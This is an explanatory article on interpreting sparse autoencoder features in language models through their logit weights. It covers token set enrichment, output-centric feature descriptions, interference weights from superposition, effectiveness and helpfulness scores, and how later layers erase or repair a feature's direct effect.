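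- Suppression features have negative skewness and low kurtosis, which suggests that they push down a set of tokens. Bloom and Lin are unsure whether a clear boundary separates them from partition features.

They also describe local context features, which have very high kurtosis and a low standard deviation, and promote a handful of tokens such as closing brackets or quotation marks. They count these as prediction features in their summary.

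The names come from earlier research on GPT-2 neurons, but the definitions differ. For example, suppression neurons have high kurtosis, whereas Bloom and Lin's suppression features have low kurtosis. The range of 0.03 to 0.07 is specific to their autoencoder, because the standard deviation grows with the length of the feature's direction.

Bloom and Lin do not give exact thresholds for their categories or the share of features in each one. Their work therefore shows that such features exist in one layer of GPT-2 Small, but not how common they are in the dictionary.

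A readable group of tokens can also have little effect on skewness and kurtosis. In GPT-2, 1% of the vocabulary is about 500 tokens. If the weights follow a normal distribution and a random 1% of them are raised by three standard deviations, kurtosis only rises from 3 to 3.6 and skewness from 0 to 0.23. A single token 30 standard deviations from the mean adds about 16 to the kurtosis, because kurtosis depends on the fourth power of the deviation.

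Some independent evidence suggests that high kurtosis goes with a single meaning. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compares neurons that other researchers had found to encode one concept each with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. This supports using kurtosis to find features worth reading, although the comparison covers neurons, not autoencoder features.

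### Testing for whole sets of tokens

Statistics of shape can suggest that a feature promotes a group of tokens without identifying the group. For that, Bloom and Lin borrow a method that biologists use to find out whether a known set of genes is unusually active in a sample. Their version, token set enrichment analysis, has four steps:

1. Make a library of token sets to test, such as all tokens written in capitals.
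2. For each feature and set, rank the vocabulary by logit weight and go down the ranking from the top. Keep a running sum that rises at every token in the set and falls at every other token. The enrichment score measures how far the sum departs from zero.
3. Plot the scores of all features for each set and look for outliers.
4. Check each outlier by drawing separate histograms for the tokens inside and outside the set.

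Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens and three of them are in the set. A common choice is to add 1/3 for each member and subtract 1/7 for each other token, so that the sum ends at zero. The sum peaks at 0.71 if the members rank first, second and fifth, but at only 0.14 if they rank third, sixth and ninth. This version of the score uses only the order of the tokens, so a feature with tiny logit weights can score as high as one with large weights.

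For feature 89, the test gave a better description than the list of top tokens. Judging by the list, the feature promotes tokens made of a space and two capital letters. But it scored highly for the set of all 2,775 tokens in capitals, and the separate histograms showed that it raises the logits of many of them. In texts where the feature is active, Bloom and Lin found that it seemed to help the model predict capitalised tokens that don't fit the two-letter pattern, which supports the broader description.

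Feature 2896 scored highly for the 300 most common boys' names and not for girls' names, but boys' names weren't its most promoted tokens. It also promotes titles such as "Mr", and its ten lowest tokens are strongly female. It often fires on punctuation that follows a male pronoun such as "he" or "his". The feature is related to gender, but "promotes boys' names" would be a poor description of it. The test only covers the token sets in its library, so when the right set is missing, it returns the closest match.

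The token sets can also contain errors. Feature 5382 had the highest score in the analysis of verb forms, for the set of verbs ending in "-ing". The software that sorted the tokens had wrongly included " Viking", "Ring" and "String" in that set, but the feature doesn't promote them, so it matches the grammatical category more closely than the set does. Sets can overlap too. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, and many English words are both.

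These scores are more useful for finding candidates than as proof. Bloom and Lin tested 5,000 features against each set, so some would score highly by chance, and they didn't calculate p-values or a false discovery rate. They also chose the 5,000 features with the highest skewness, which excludes suppression features almost by definition.

### Writing descriptions from promoted tokens

Most automated feature descriptions come from a language model that is given only the texts on which the feature fires. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, instead gave a language model the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest, and asked it to describe the feature. In a second method, they amplified the feature on 32 short random prompts and used the tokens whose logits changed most.

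They judged each description in two ways. To test the input side, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. To test the output side, they amplified the feature while the model being studied wrote text, and did the same with two random features. The description passed if a language model could use it to tell which of the three sets of texts came from amplifying the described feature. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

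For features in the residual stream of Google's Gemma-2 2B, descriptions from logit weights passed the output test 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for descriptions from activating texts. On the input test, descriptions from logit weights passed 50.1% of the time, compared with 56.6% for those from activating texts. Descriptions that combined the sources beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests.

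Descriptions from logit weights do not always do better on the output test. For residual-stream features in Llama-3.1 8B, descriptions from activating texts scored higher, 71.8% to 64.2%. For features of Gemma-2's MLP layers, descriptions from logit weights scored 37.2%, barely above chance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually, so a single feature may be harder to use for steering. A low score may therefore be due as much to the feature's weak effect on the text as to a bad description.

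A stronger argument for the method is that it takes less computation. Describing all MLP features in Gemma-2 2B takes an estimated 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations using logit weights and 3.9 × 10¹⁶ using activating texts, about 140 times as many. But some features are hard to describe with tokens, such as one that tracks a word's position in the text.

The usual ways of scoring descriptions may hide the benefit of including outputs. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B by hand and compared them with explanations from Delphi, a widely used program that works from activating texts. For 7 of the 50, Delphi described the inputs of a feature that seemed mainly to predict the next token. One of these, feature 11, anticipates words related to applications. A human explanation describing this role scored 55% when a language model used it to predict which sentences activate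 the feature, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. This score measures only how well an explanation predicts activation, not whether it describes the output correctly. The sample is small, but the problem applies to any comparison that uses activation scores alone.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from an agent that collects its own evidence about a feature and revises its description in response to feedback. The agent scored 38.9 points higher on outputs than the amplification method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. It measures outputs by intervening on the feature rather than simply reading its top tokens, so we can infer little about logit weights from the gain.

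Avrahamy and colleagues describe neurons using their weights. They rotate a neuron's weight vector until its projection onto the vocabulary has high kurtosis, which separates the neuron's mixed meanings into directions with clearer themes. They then combine descriptions of these directions into one for the neuron. In direct comparisons, a language model chose the combined descriptions two to three times as often as those from optimised activation-based methods. The lead nearly vanished on the most strongly activating texts when the rival description used both activating texts and vocabulary projections. The comparisons concern what activates a neuron, and the combined descriptions come from its input weights, so the result supports projecting weights onto the vocabulary in general more than reading outputs from logit weights.

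### Why triggers and promoted tokens differ

A feature fires in response to the text so far, while its logit weights show which next tokens it promotes. For a feature that fires on Arabic text, the two match, because Arabic usually follows Arabic. They often differ when the feature captures how words combine. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the paper by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, describes a feature in Gemma-2 that fires on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". Its top tokens by logit weight are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". Together, the lists suggest that the feature helps complete phrases like "election year". Another feature fires on sentences about business competition and promotes tokens related to war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Either list alone would give a misleading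 description of these features.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features whose descriptions had passed both of their tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the promoted tokens expressed a more general version of the concept in the activating texts. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. Liu and colleagues found that 70.7% of features with reliable descriptions on both sides had different input and output meanings. Their higher figure may come partly from a stricter standard, since they asked whether the meanings were equivalent and measured outputs by intervention. Both studies included only features with a usable description on each side, so the percentages don't apply to a whole dictionary.

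Agreement between the tokens that trigger a feature and its top tokens can be misleading too. The residual stream carries information about the current token as well as predictions of the next one. A feature that represents the current token can have that token at the top of its list, particularly in models like Gemma-2 that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Liu and Deng compared the tokens that match a feature's encoder with those its decoder promotes, and found that models with shared and separate matrices behave differently.

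Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate 1,850 features in Gemma-2 2B that never fired on a large collection of text, using prompts based on the tokens from their two output-based methods. They succeeded for 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. For 423 of the 576 features they activated, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. They made about 1,600 attempts per feature, so some of these successes may be accidental, but the result suggests that the top tokens of many residual-stream features also activate them.

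*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) uses two scores to distinguish what residual-stream features in Gemma-2 detect from how they affect the model's output. The input score measures how well a feature's top tokens match the text that activates it, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on generated text. Features with high input scores were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they looked relevant to the intended concept. A top-token list that repeats the activating words may therefore describe what the feature detects but give little indication of what it makes the model write.

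## Telling functional logit weights from interference

Some tokens rank high on a feature's list of logit weights by accident. Their weights, called interference weights, exist because many features and tokens share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. Interference weights don't improve the model's predictions and may make them slightly worse, yet they can be as large as the useful weights. Distinguishing the two requires information about the text the model processes, because the weights alone don't show which tokens could plausibly come next when the feature is active.

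### Why a narrow residual stream produces unwanted weights

In GPT-2 Small, a feature's 768-entry vector in the residual stream determines 50,257 logit weights, each the vector's dot product with one token's column of the unembedding matrix. At most 768 of these weights can vary independently, and their values fix the rest. Wider models have the same problem. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions for more than 128,000 tokens, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives this mismatch as a clear case of superposition.

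The running example avoids the problem only because its stream has four entries and its vocabulary has four tokens. Suppose the vocabulary gains a fifth token E with the column (2, 1, 1, 0), which is the sum of the columns for B and C. Every feature's weight for E is then the sum of its weights for B and C. The example's feature has centred weights of 2 for B and 1 for C, so its weight for E is 3. No feature can raise the logits of B and C without also raising the logit of E. If E never appears in the contexts where B and C do, the feature's weight of 3 for E is interference.

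Training could move E's column elsewhere, but it would then overlap with other columns. In a wide stream, these overlaps are small on average. The dot product of two random unit vectors with 768 entries has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. But among 50,257 random token columns, the ten closest to a feature's direction would have dot products of roughly 0.13 to 0.15, even if the feature had nothing to do with those tokens. Real unembedding columns aren't random, so these numbers only indicate the scale of the effect. Widening the stream reduces the overlaps gradually. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that, under strong superposition, the loss from imperfect representation is inversely proportional to the model's dimension.

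A weight isn't necessarily interference just because it comes from overlap. If E usually appeared in the same contexts as B and C, its weight of 3 would help the model. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) similarly argues that overlap between correlated features can reinforce the signal instead of adding noise. According to *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), the amount of interference depends jointly on the directions and the activation statistics. An unwanted weight doesn't increase the loss while its feature is off, and barely increases it when the token is already very unlikely, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove it.

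### Matched features with different logit weights

The first evidence for interference in logit weights came from Bricken and colleagues, who trained an autoencoder on each of two models that differed only in their random initialization. For every feature in the first autoencoder, they found the feature in the second whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

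The activations of the two Arabic-script features match especially closely, with a correlation of 0.91 over about 41 million tokens, but their logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. On a scatter plot of these weights with one point per token, the Arabic tokens cluster at the top right, where both features have high weights. The other tokens form a cloud around the centre with almost no pattern. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model would ideally give the tokens in this cloud weights of zero but can't because of superposition.

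Two features can promote nearly the same tokens even with such a low correlation. Suppose both features raise the same 1% of tokens by 5.5 standard deviations, and all the remaining variation is independent noise. The promoted tokens are then clearly separate from the others in both models, but the correlation is only 0.23 because the noise affects every token and the shared increase affects only 1% of them.

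In a second, more extreme pair, both features fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and both predict the full stop that follows. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. The full stop is the only token with a high weight in both models. In a vocabulary of 50,000, one shared token raised by 10 standard deviations would add only about 0.002 to the correlation. Chance correlations among the other tokens would typically be about twice that size, so they could easily determine the sign of the overall correlation.

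These comparisons show that most of the weights are not reproducible, but those weights may still be useful. Two models might split the same computation differently among their features, so that a useful weight in one has no counterpart in the other. Ruling this out requires measuring how the weights affect the predictions.

### Weighting by the token that follows

Bricken and colleagues' remedy was to compare features only on the tokens that actually occur. At each position in a sample of text, they multiplied the feature's activation by its logit weight for the next token in the text:

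attribution at position j = f_i(j) × w_i(token at position j + 1)

The values for all sampled positions make up the feature's attribution vector, and the attribution similarity of two features is the correlation between their vectors. If both journal features had an activation of 2 on "pone" and weights of 5 and 4 for the full stop, their attributions would be 10 and 8 there and zero everywhere else. The vectors would correlate perfectly, regardless of the features' weights for the rest of the vocabulary.

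Attribution similarity agreed closely with activation similarity across the dictionary, so features that fire on the same tokens in the two models also tend to help predict the same tokens. Part of this agreement is automatic, because each attribution contains the activation as a factor. Two features that are off at the same positions both have zero attribution there, whatever their logit weights.

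The measure also captures little of the harm a weight can do. If a feature strongly promotes a token that never follows, that weight never enters the attribution vector, even though it takes probability away from the correct token. This effect would appear in the softmax denominator, which Bricken and colleagues left out. They chose the approximation because ablating every feature at every position would have taken a lot of compute.

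### Interference in a toy model

In a toy model, researchers can decide in advance which connections should exist. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network to compress a list of feature values x into fewer numbers and then recover it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The product U = WᵀW contains the effective weight from each input feature to each output. These are virtual weights, which connect two units through a narrower layer and don't exist as separate parameters. A logit weight is a virtual weight from a feature to a token.

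With enough dimensions, the network could make U the identity matrix, so that each feature affected only its own output. Olah and colleagues gave it only 20 dimensions for 100 features, each active 2% of the time. A product through 20 dimensions has rank at most 20, while the identity matrix for 100 features has rank 100, so some unwanted weights are unavoidable. For 100 unit vectors in 20 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap between different vectors is at least 0.20.

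Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different starting point. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The scatter plot comparing the two networks resembles those for the pairs of language-model features. But most useful weights in this network are easy to recognise by size, unlike those of the base64 feature, so the researchers built a harder version whose target was ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix of connections between features. With 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped strongly in size.

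Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. In the first, interference is the difference between the observed weight and an ideal weight, which is the value it would have if training could set every virtual weight directly. In the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. If the ideal weight were 1 and the observed weight 0.7, the interference would be −0.3 under the first definition. Under the second, the whole weight would be useful, because removing it would raise the loss.

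Applying either definition to every pair of features in a large model takes a lot of computation. Olah and colleagues therefore compared the loss effect with scores that need less computation, including the weight's size, how often it has an effect and its average contribution to the target. These scores looked more promising when the researchers measured how much useful loss reduction each one preserved than when they counted every useful weight equally, because overlooking a weight that barely affects the loss does little harm.

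Olah and colleagues call the work preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence. The toy networks most resembled the language model's results when training stopped early, and the researchers couldn't find a version of the harder network that kept the resemblance to the end of training. The toy networks show that superposition can produce the observed patterns, but a real language model could produce them for other reasons.

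In a later experiment on the toy model with 128 features, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learned a ranking of the virtual weights and set all but the highest-ranked ones to zero. With the best number of weights kept, the loss was lower than in the original network. Removing the weights together gives stronger evidence that they are harmful than removing them one at a time, because it includes interactions between them.

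### A language model with exact direct paths

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same effect in a model trained on real text. Their transformer has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation or biases, so a feature's direct effect on the logits is exactly its activation times d W_U, with no normalisation scale to freeze or average. They replace the MLP layer with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, and add the transcoder's reconstruction error back at each position to reproduce the original model's output.

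They wrote the whole model as six families of virtual weights. Three families lead to the logits, one from the current token or its position, one from transcoder features, and one from earlier tokens or positions through attention. Two lead to the transcoder features, directly or through attention, and the last determines which positions the attention heads attend to. The model has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times its number of parameters. Only 16.8 million of them, about 5%, connect features to logits.

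One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in the capitalised titles of academic papers. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and position favours "Mrs", attention favours "ely" and the MLP layer favours "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it fairly high scores.

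The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The example is convincing because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly trained autoencoder or transcoder can't be responsible, as it could be for a feature's odd logit weight.

### Measuring effectiveness

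Turner and colleagues score each weight by how much it changes the model's output probabilities, which they call its effectiveness. Suppose a source with activation s has a weight w to token j, so that it adds a = sw to that token's logit. Let p be the token's probability with the weight in place. Removing the weight multiplies the softmax denominator by

r = 1 − p(1 − e^−a)

The log-probability of token j then falls by a + log r, and the log-probability of every other token falls by log r. Averaging these changes with the original probabilities gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

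divergence = p(a + log r) + (1 − p) log r = pa + log r

For small a, log r is approximately −pa + ½p(1 − p)a². The terms in pa cancel, which leaves ½p(1 − p)a². Averaging over the text and taking out the fixed weight gives

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where E is the average over all token positions. The unit is the nat, the same unit as the model's loss when it uses natural logarithms.

The factor p(1 − p) makes effectiveness differ from raw size. It is close to zero for a token that has almost no chance of coming next, and also for one that is almost certain. For a source with s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.000001 has an effectiveness of ½ × 9 × 0.000001, or 0.0000045. A weight of 0.5 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of ½ × 0.25 × 0.16, or 0.02. The smaller weight is more than 4,000 times as effective, but a list sorted by logit weight would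 put the larger one first.

The approximation is good enough for this ranking. The exact divergences are 0.0000020 and 0.018, so the formula overstates the first by a factor of about two and the second by about 10%.

Averaging over the text also lowers the scores of rarely active features. If the source in the example were active at only 1% of positions, both scores would be 100 times smaller.

The effectiveness of a single weight depends on the feature's zero point, because removing a weight means setting it to zero. In the running example, the weight for A is 6 before mean-centring and 4 after, so its score is 2.25 times as high without centring, even though the predictions are the same. Scores for single weights should therefore be reported with the zero point used. The score for a whole feature does not depend on the zero point, because it uses the probability-weighted variance of all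 the feature's contributions.

### Measuring helpfulness

A weight can be effective and still make the predictions worse. Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed, so it is positive for a weight that improves the predictions. The loss at one position is −log of the probability of the token that actually follows. From the changes in log-probability above, removing the weight changes the loss by

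- a + log r if token j comes next
- log r if another token comes next

For weights that lead to the logits this formula is exact, and it requires no extra run of the model. The two example weights compare as follows:

| | Weight 3, p = 0.000001 | Weight 0.5, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.0000045 | 0.02 |
| Change in loss on removal, if the token comes next | 3.0 | 0.418 |
| Change in loss on removal, if it doesn't | −0.00000095 | −0.082 |
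| How often the token must come next for the weight to help | 0.00003% | 16.4% |

The last row shows the frequency at which the gains and losses cancel. Removing the weight of 0.5 would lower the token's probability from 20% to 13.2%. The weight improves the average prediction if the token comes next more than 16.4% of the time and worsens it otherwise.

A positive weight to a token that never comes next, like the one from "IN" to "utions", always raises the loss, though the increase can be tiny. In the table, removing the weight of 3 lowers the loss by less than a millionth of a nat each time the token doesn't follow. A negative weight to such a token always lowers the loss, usually by a similarly tiny amount.

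Most weights help at some positions and hurt at others, so finding the sign of the average takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate helpfulness for random samples of weights. Effectiveness takes less computation to estimate because the average in its formula doesn't contain w. For weights to the logits, the researchers collected that average for every source and token in one pass through about 537 million tokens, then multiplied by ½w².

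### Large weights that help and large weights that don't

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list. Upper-case continuations rank highest, with "T" first and "E" second, while the "utions" weight scores about a thousand times lower than the most effective ones. Raw weights from "IN" follow a roughly normal distribution, and the median size is about a third of the largest. Effectiveness varies over ten orders of magnitude, with a median 10,000 times lower than the maximum. A weight of ordinary size can therefore be one of the most important.

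The raw logit weights of one feature that fires on Chinese text already describe it well. The largest weights are on the Chinese full stop and on byte tokens that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. The most negative weights suppress tokens in Latin script, such as "European". Sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. Discarding all large logit weights as possible interference would therefore lose a correct description of this feature.

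For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest raw weights go to tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones near the top. High effectiveness shows only that a weight changes the output, so determining whether a particular connection is useful still requires measuring its helpfulness.

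The pattern is clearer across the whole model. Turner and colleagues estimated helpfulness for 1,111 weights, sampled to include many of the most effective. The least effective weights did almost nothing, those in the middle were some helpful and some harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one.

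### How much of the model is interference

Turner and colleagues tested how many weights the model could do without by removing them in order, starting with the least effective, and measuring the loss on new text.

| Share of all virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

The original loss is 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens, so removing 85% of the weights loses about 1.4% of the model's improvement over uniform guessing. Removing 99% badly damages the predictions. Removing weights by raw size does far worse than removing them by effectiveness at every level of removal.

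The percentages in the table cover all six families together, and only about 5% of the weights connect features to logits, so the results don't mean that a researcher could discard 70% of a typical feature's logit weights with the same effect. When Turner and colleagues pruned each family separately, pruning by effectiveness worked better than pruning by raw size in all of them except for negative weights from features to logits.

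One possible reason for this exception is that effectiveness uses the token's probability with the weight in place. If a weight of −3 has pushed a token down to 1%, removing the weight would bring the token back to about 17%. The formula gives this weight a score of 0.045, but the exact divergence is 0.145. The more strongly a feature suppresses a token, the more the formula can underestimate the weight's effect. The exact expression pa + log r is therefore safer for tokens at the bottom of a feature's list.

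Removing interference also leaves far too many weights to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping about 2.4% of all weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. But 2.4% of the 331 million weights is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimates add up the effects of single weights, so they may not hold when many weights are removed at once.

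In the same sample, the positive helpfulness values add up to about 13 times the negative ones. Interference is therefore a bigger problem for someone reading a list of weights than for the model's predictions.

### Applying the scores to other models

A feature in the last layer of a larger model has the same kind of direct path, apart from the final normalisation. With the scale σ frozen, f/σ takes the place of s:

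effectiveness = ½ w² E[(f/σ)² p(1 − p)]

For a GPT-2 Small dictionary with 24,576 features, this requires one running average for each of the 1.2 billion logit weights. A researcher interested in only a few features can compute the averages for those alone. Turner and colleagues think the scores could be useful for effects on logits in other settings, but would take too much computation for the other families of weights in the largest models. They also found that effectiveness gives similar results to an older, simpler score, the weight's average contribution over a body of text.

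The paper's model is a limited guide to how much interference to expect in other models. It was trained on about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. More training might remove some harmful weights, and a wider residual stream should make accidental overlaps smaller. Some of the transcoder's features also respond to several unrelated things, so an odd logit weight may reflect a second meaning of the feature instead of interference. This last problem affects the French and Chinese examples but not the "utions" example.

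Both scores also depend on the text used to compute them. Turner and colleagues trained and tested their model on documents labelled as English or code, where the next token is rarely likely to be Arabic. The same weights to Arabic tokens could have a noticeable effect on Arabic text. Deliberately unusual inputs are another risk. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* points out that they can activate features in combinations that ordinary text never produces. A researcher describing what a feature normally does can leave out low-scoring weights, but someone studying how a model might fail should keep them.

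## Attributing features in earlier layers

A feature at layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, unlike one in a one-layer model, has about 30 blocks after it, and each block's output can change when the feature is active. Logit weights leave out those changes, so an early feature's logit weights can be far too small, unrelated to its real effect, or of the wrong sign.

### The direct term is one path among many

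Let h be the residual stream just after the feature's layer, f the feature's activation, u the vector it adds to the stream per unit of activation, and R(h) everything that the later layers add. With the final scale frozen and the rest of the normalisation folded into W_U, the feature's effect on the logits is

total effect = f u W_U + [R(h) − R(h − f u)] W_U

As in Wendler's formula, the first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect, written here as the difference between what the later layers add with the feature and without it.

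For a small change in activation, derivatives can replace the bracket. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write J_k for the Jacobian of the k-th later attention or MLP layer, which is the matrix of rates at which the layer's output changes with its input. In row-vector notation their formula is

effect per unit of activation = u (I + J_1)(I + J_2) … (I + J_m) W_U

where the identity matrix I stands for the residual connection, which passes the stream on unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives 2^m terms, one for each path through the later layers. Ten later blocks contain 20 attention and MLP layers, so there are over a million paths. The logit weights u W_U are the single term that takes the identity every time, and nothing guarantees that this term is the largest.

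In the running example, the feature writes u = (3, 1, 0, 0) and has centred logit weights of 6, 2, 1 and −1. Suppose a later MLP neuron takes the second entry of the stream as its input and writes (−4, 0, 0, 0) per unit of activation. As long as the neuron is active, each unit of the feature adds one unit to the neuron's activation.

| Effect per unit of activation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
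| Direct | 6 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Through the later neuron | −10 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Total | −4 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A falls from the top of the list to the bottom, and D rises from the bottom to the top. In a text where the neuron stays at zero, the total effect equals the direct effect. If the neuron is active at half of all positions, the average effects are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which don't match the feature's effects at any position. A feature's total effect can differ from text to text even though its logit weights are fixed.

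### Later layers that compute something else

A feature in an early layer may serve mainly as an input to later computation. Lee and colleagues describe a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small whose top tokens by logit weight include "resil", "soDeliveryDate", "Haram" and "SCP", with only "biologist" and "ecology" hinting at a theme. When they propagated the feature's direction through the later layers' Jacobians, the top tokens included "forestry", "deforestation", "WWF" and "zoo". They chose the example to illustrate their method, but it shows that a feature's theme can be barely visible in its direct logit weights.

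Other features affect which tokens the model attends to. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's direction by the next attention layer's query and key matrices to get a simulated attention score for every pair of features in every head. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten highest-scoring keys received over 95% of its attention. They found such features at every depth in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Removing one on real text changed attention in that head far more than removing a comparable feature did, by a median factor of at least 43. In most layers of the Gemma models, features with coherent top tokens were less involved in attention than the others. An unreadable list of top tokens is therefore weak evidence that a feature does nothing.

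Lee and colleagues also propose that each later layer responds only to a small part of a feature's direction, the part that lies in a layer-specific subspace they call a channel. They took 1,000 features from each layer of GPT-2 Small, computed how every later layer responds to each feature, and fitted a rank-64 map from features to responses for each of the 66 pairs of layers. Maps to the same later layer had much more similar column spaces than maps to different later layers. Since a map's column space contains the later layer's responses, this is good evidence that a layer writes its responses into a consistent subspace. Testing whether it also reads from a consistent subspace would require the same comparison for the row spaces, which contain the parts of features that the layer responds to.

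### Erasure

A later layer can also remove what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components do this to free space in the residual stream, since a model has far more neurons and head outputs than stream dimensions. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case of such removal in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream.

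They tracked how much of a head's output b remains in a later stream vector a with the projection ratio

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / |b|²

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means nothing is left along its direction. On 300 samples of the model's training text, the ratio for one head in layer 0 stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 91% of the output.

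To test whether these six heads were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the input to the six heads' value vectors, which determine what a head copies. The ratio after the layer then stayed at 0.91, so the six heads had been reading the first head's output and writing in the opposite direction, which removed it.

Direct logit attribution counts what one head writes and what other heads erase as separate contributions. Across 30 samples, Janiak and colleagues compared the contributions of the writing head and the erasing heads to the logit gap between the model's top two tokens. The correlation was −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the writing head's apparent contribution on average. The sum of all contributions is still correct, but the writing head's share alone doesn't measure its influence on the prediction.

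The researchers then wrote prompts that exploit this. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly ranks "bottom" above "top", and direct logit attribution attributes a large part of this to the writing head. But the head's contribution stayed about the same when they replaced its input with 300 unrelated texts, while four other heads lost their high contributions. This shows that the writing head isn't using the prompt to favor "bottom". The test alone doesn't rule out that the head favors "bottom" by a constant amount whatever its input, so the conclusion that it contributes nothing also depends on the evidence of erasure.

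The study covers one head in one small model, but the same measurement would work for an autoencoder feature, with f u in place of the head's output. If later layers removed 90% of what the running example's feature writes, its weights of 6, 2, 1 and −1 would shrink to 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. Only the size of the original weights would be wrong, not the order of the tokens, so a list of top tokens would not reveal the error.

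### Self-repair

Self-repair can come from later components as well as from the final normalisation, and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) lists several studies that observed it. An early example used GPT-2 Small and prompts where the model has to name the person who receives something. Name mover heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers removed them, backup heads partly replaced them, and other heads that normally push the name's logit down did so less. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, which became known as the Hydra effect. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair in 2024 partly to LayerNorm and partly to a small number of neurons that stop erasing.

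When later neurons erase part of a feature's effect, removing the feature can appear to trigger self-repair. Suppose a feature directly adds 6 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 4. Removing the feature also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 2. The later layers seem to have repaired most of the damage, but the feature had raised the logit by only 2 overall.

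A backup head also makes removal lower the logit by 2, but for a different reason. It adds nothing while the feature is present and 4 once the feature is gone. In this case, the feature did supply 6 in the ordinary run. A small effect on removal therefore doesn't show whether the direct attribution was wrong. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to check what the later component was doing before the removal.

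*Every Ablation Is a Dose* criticises earlier work for looking for compensating components mostly after deleting something. Its own experiments vary the strength of an intervention on one part of the model and measure how the total effect of a direction in another part changes. This matters for autoencoder features because one feature usually changes the residual stream much less than a whole head or layer does. Intervening on a feature may therefore trigger less compensation, or none if a backup responds only to large changes, so results for heads and layers don't show how much compensation to expect for features.

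### How readable token lists vary with depth

If the direct path matters less in early layers, fewer early features might be expected to have a coherent list of top tokens. Liu and Deng tested the lists at every layer of three models. They started with 23 possible measures, kept three that were only moderately correlated, and counted a feature as semantic if it passed all three:

- Levenshtein similarity measures how alike the ten top tokens are in spelling. For each pair it is 1 minus the number of single-character edits between them, divided by the length of the longer token. "trust" and "distrust" score 1 − 3/8, or about 0.63.
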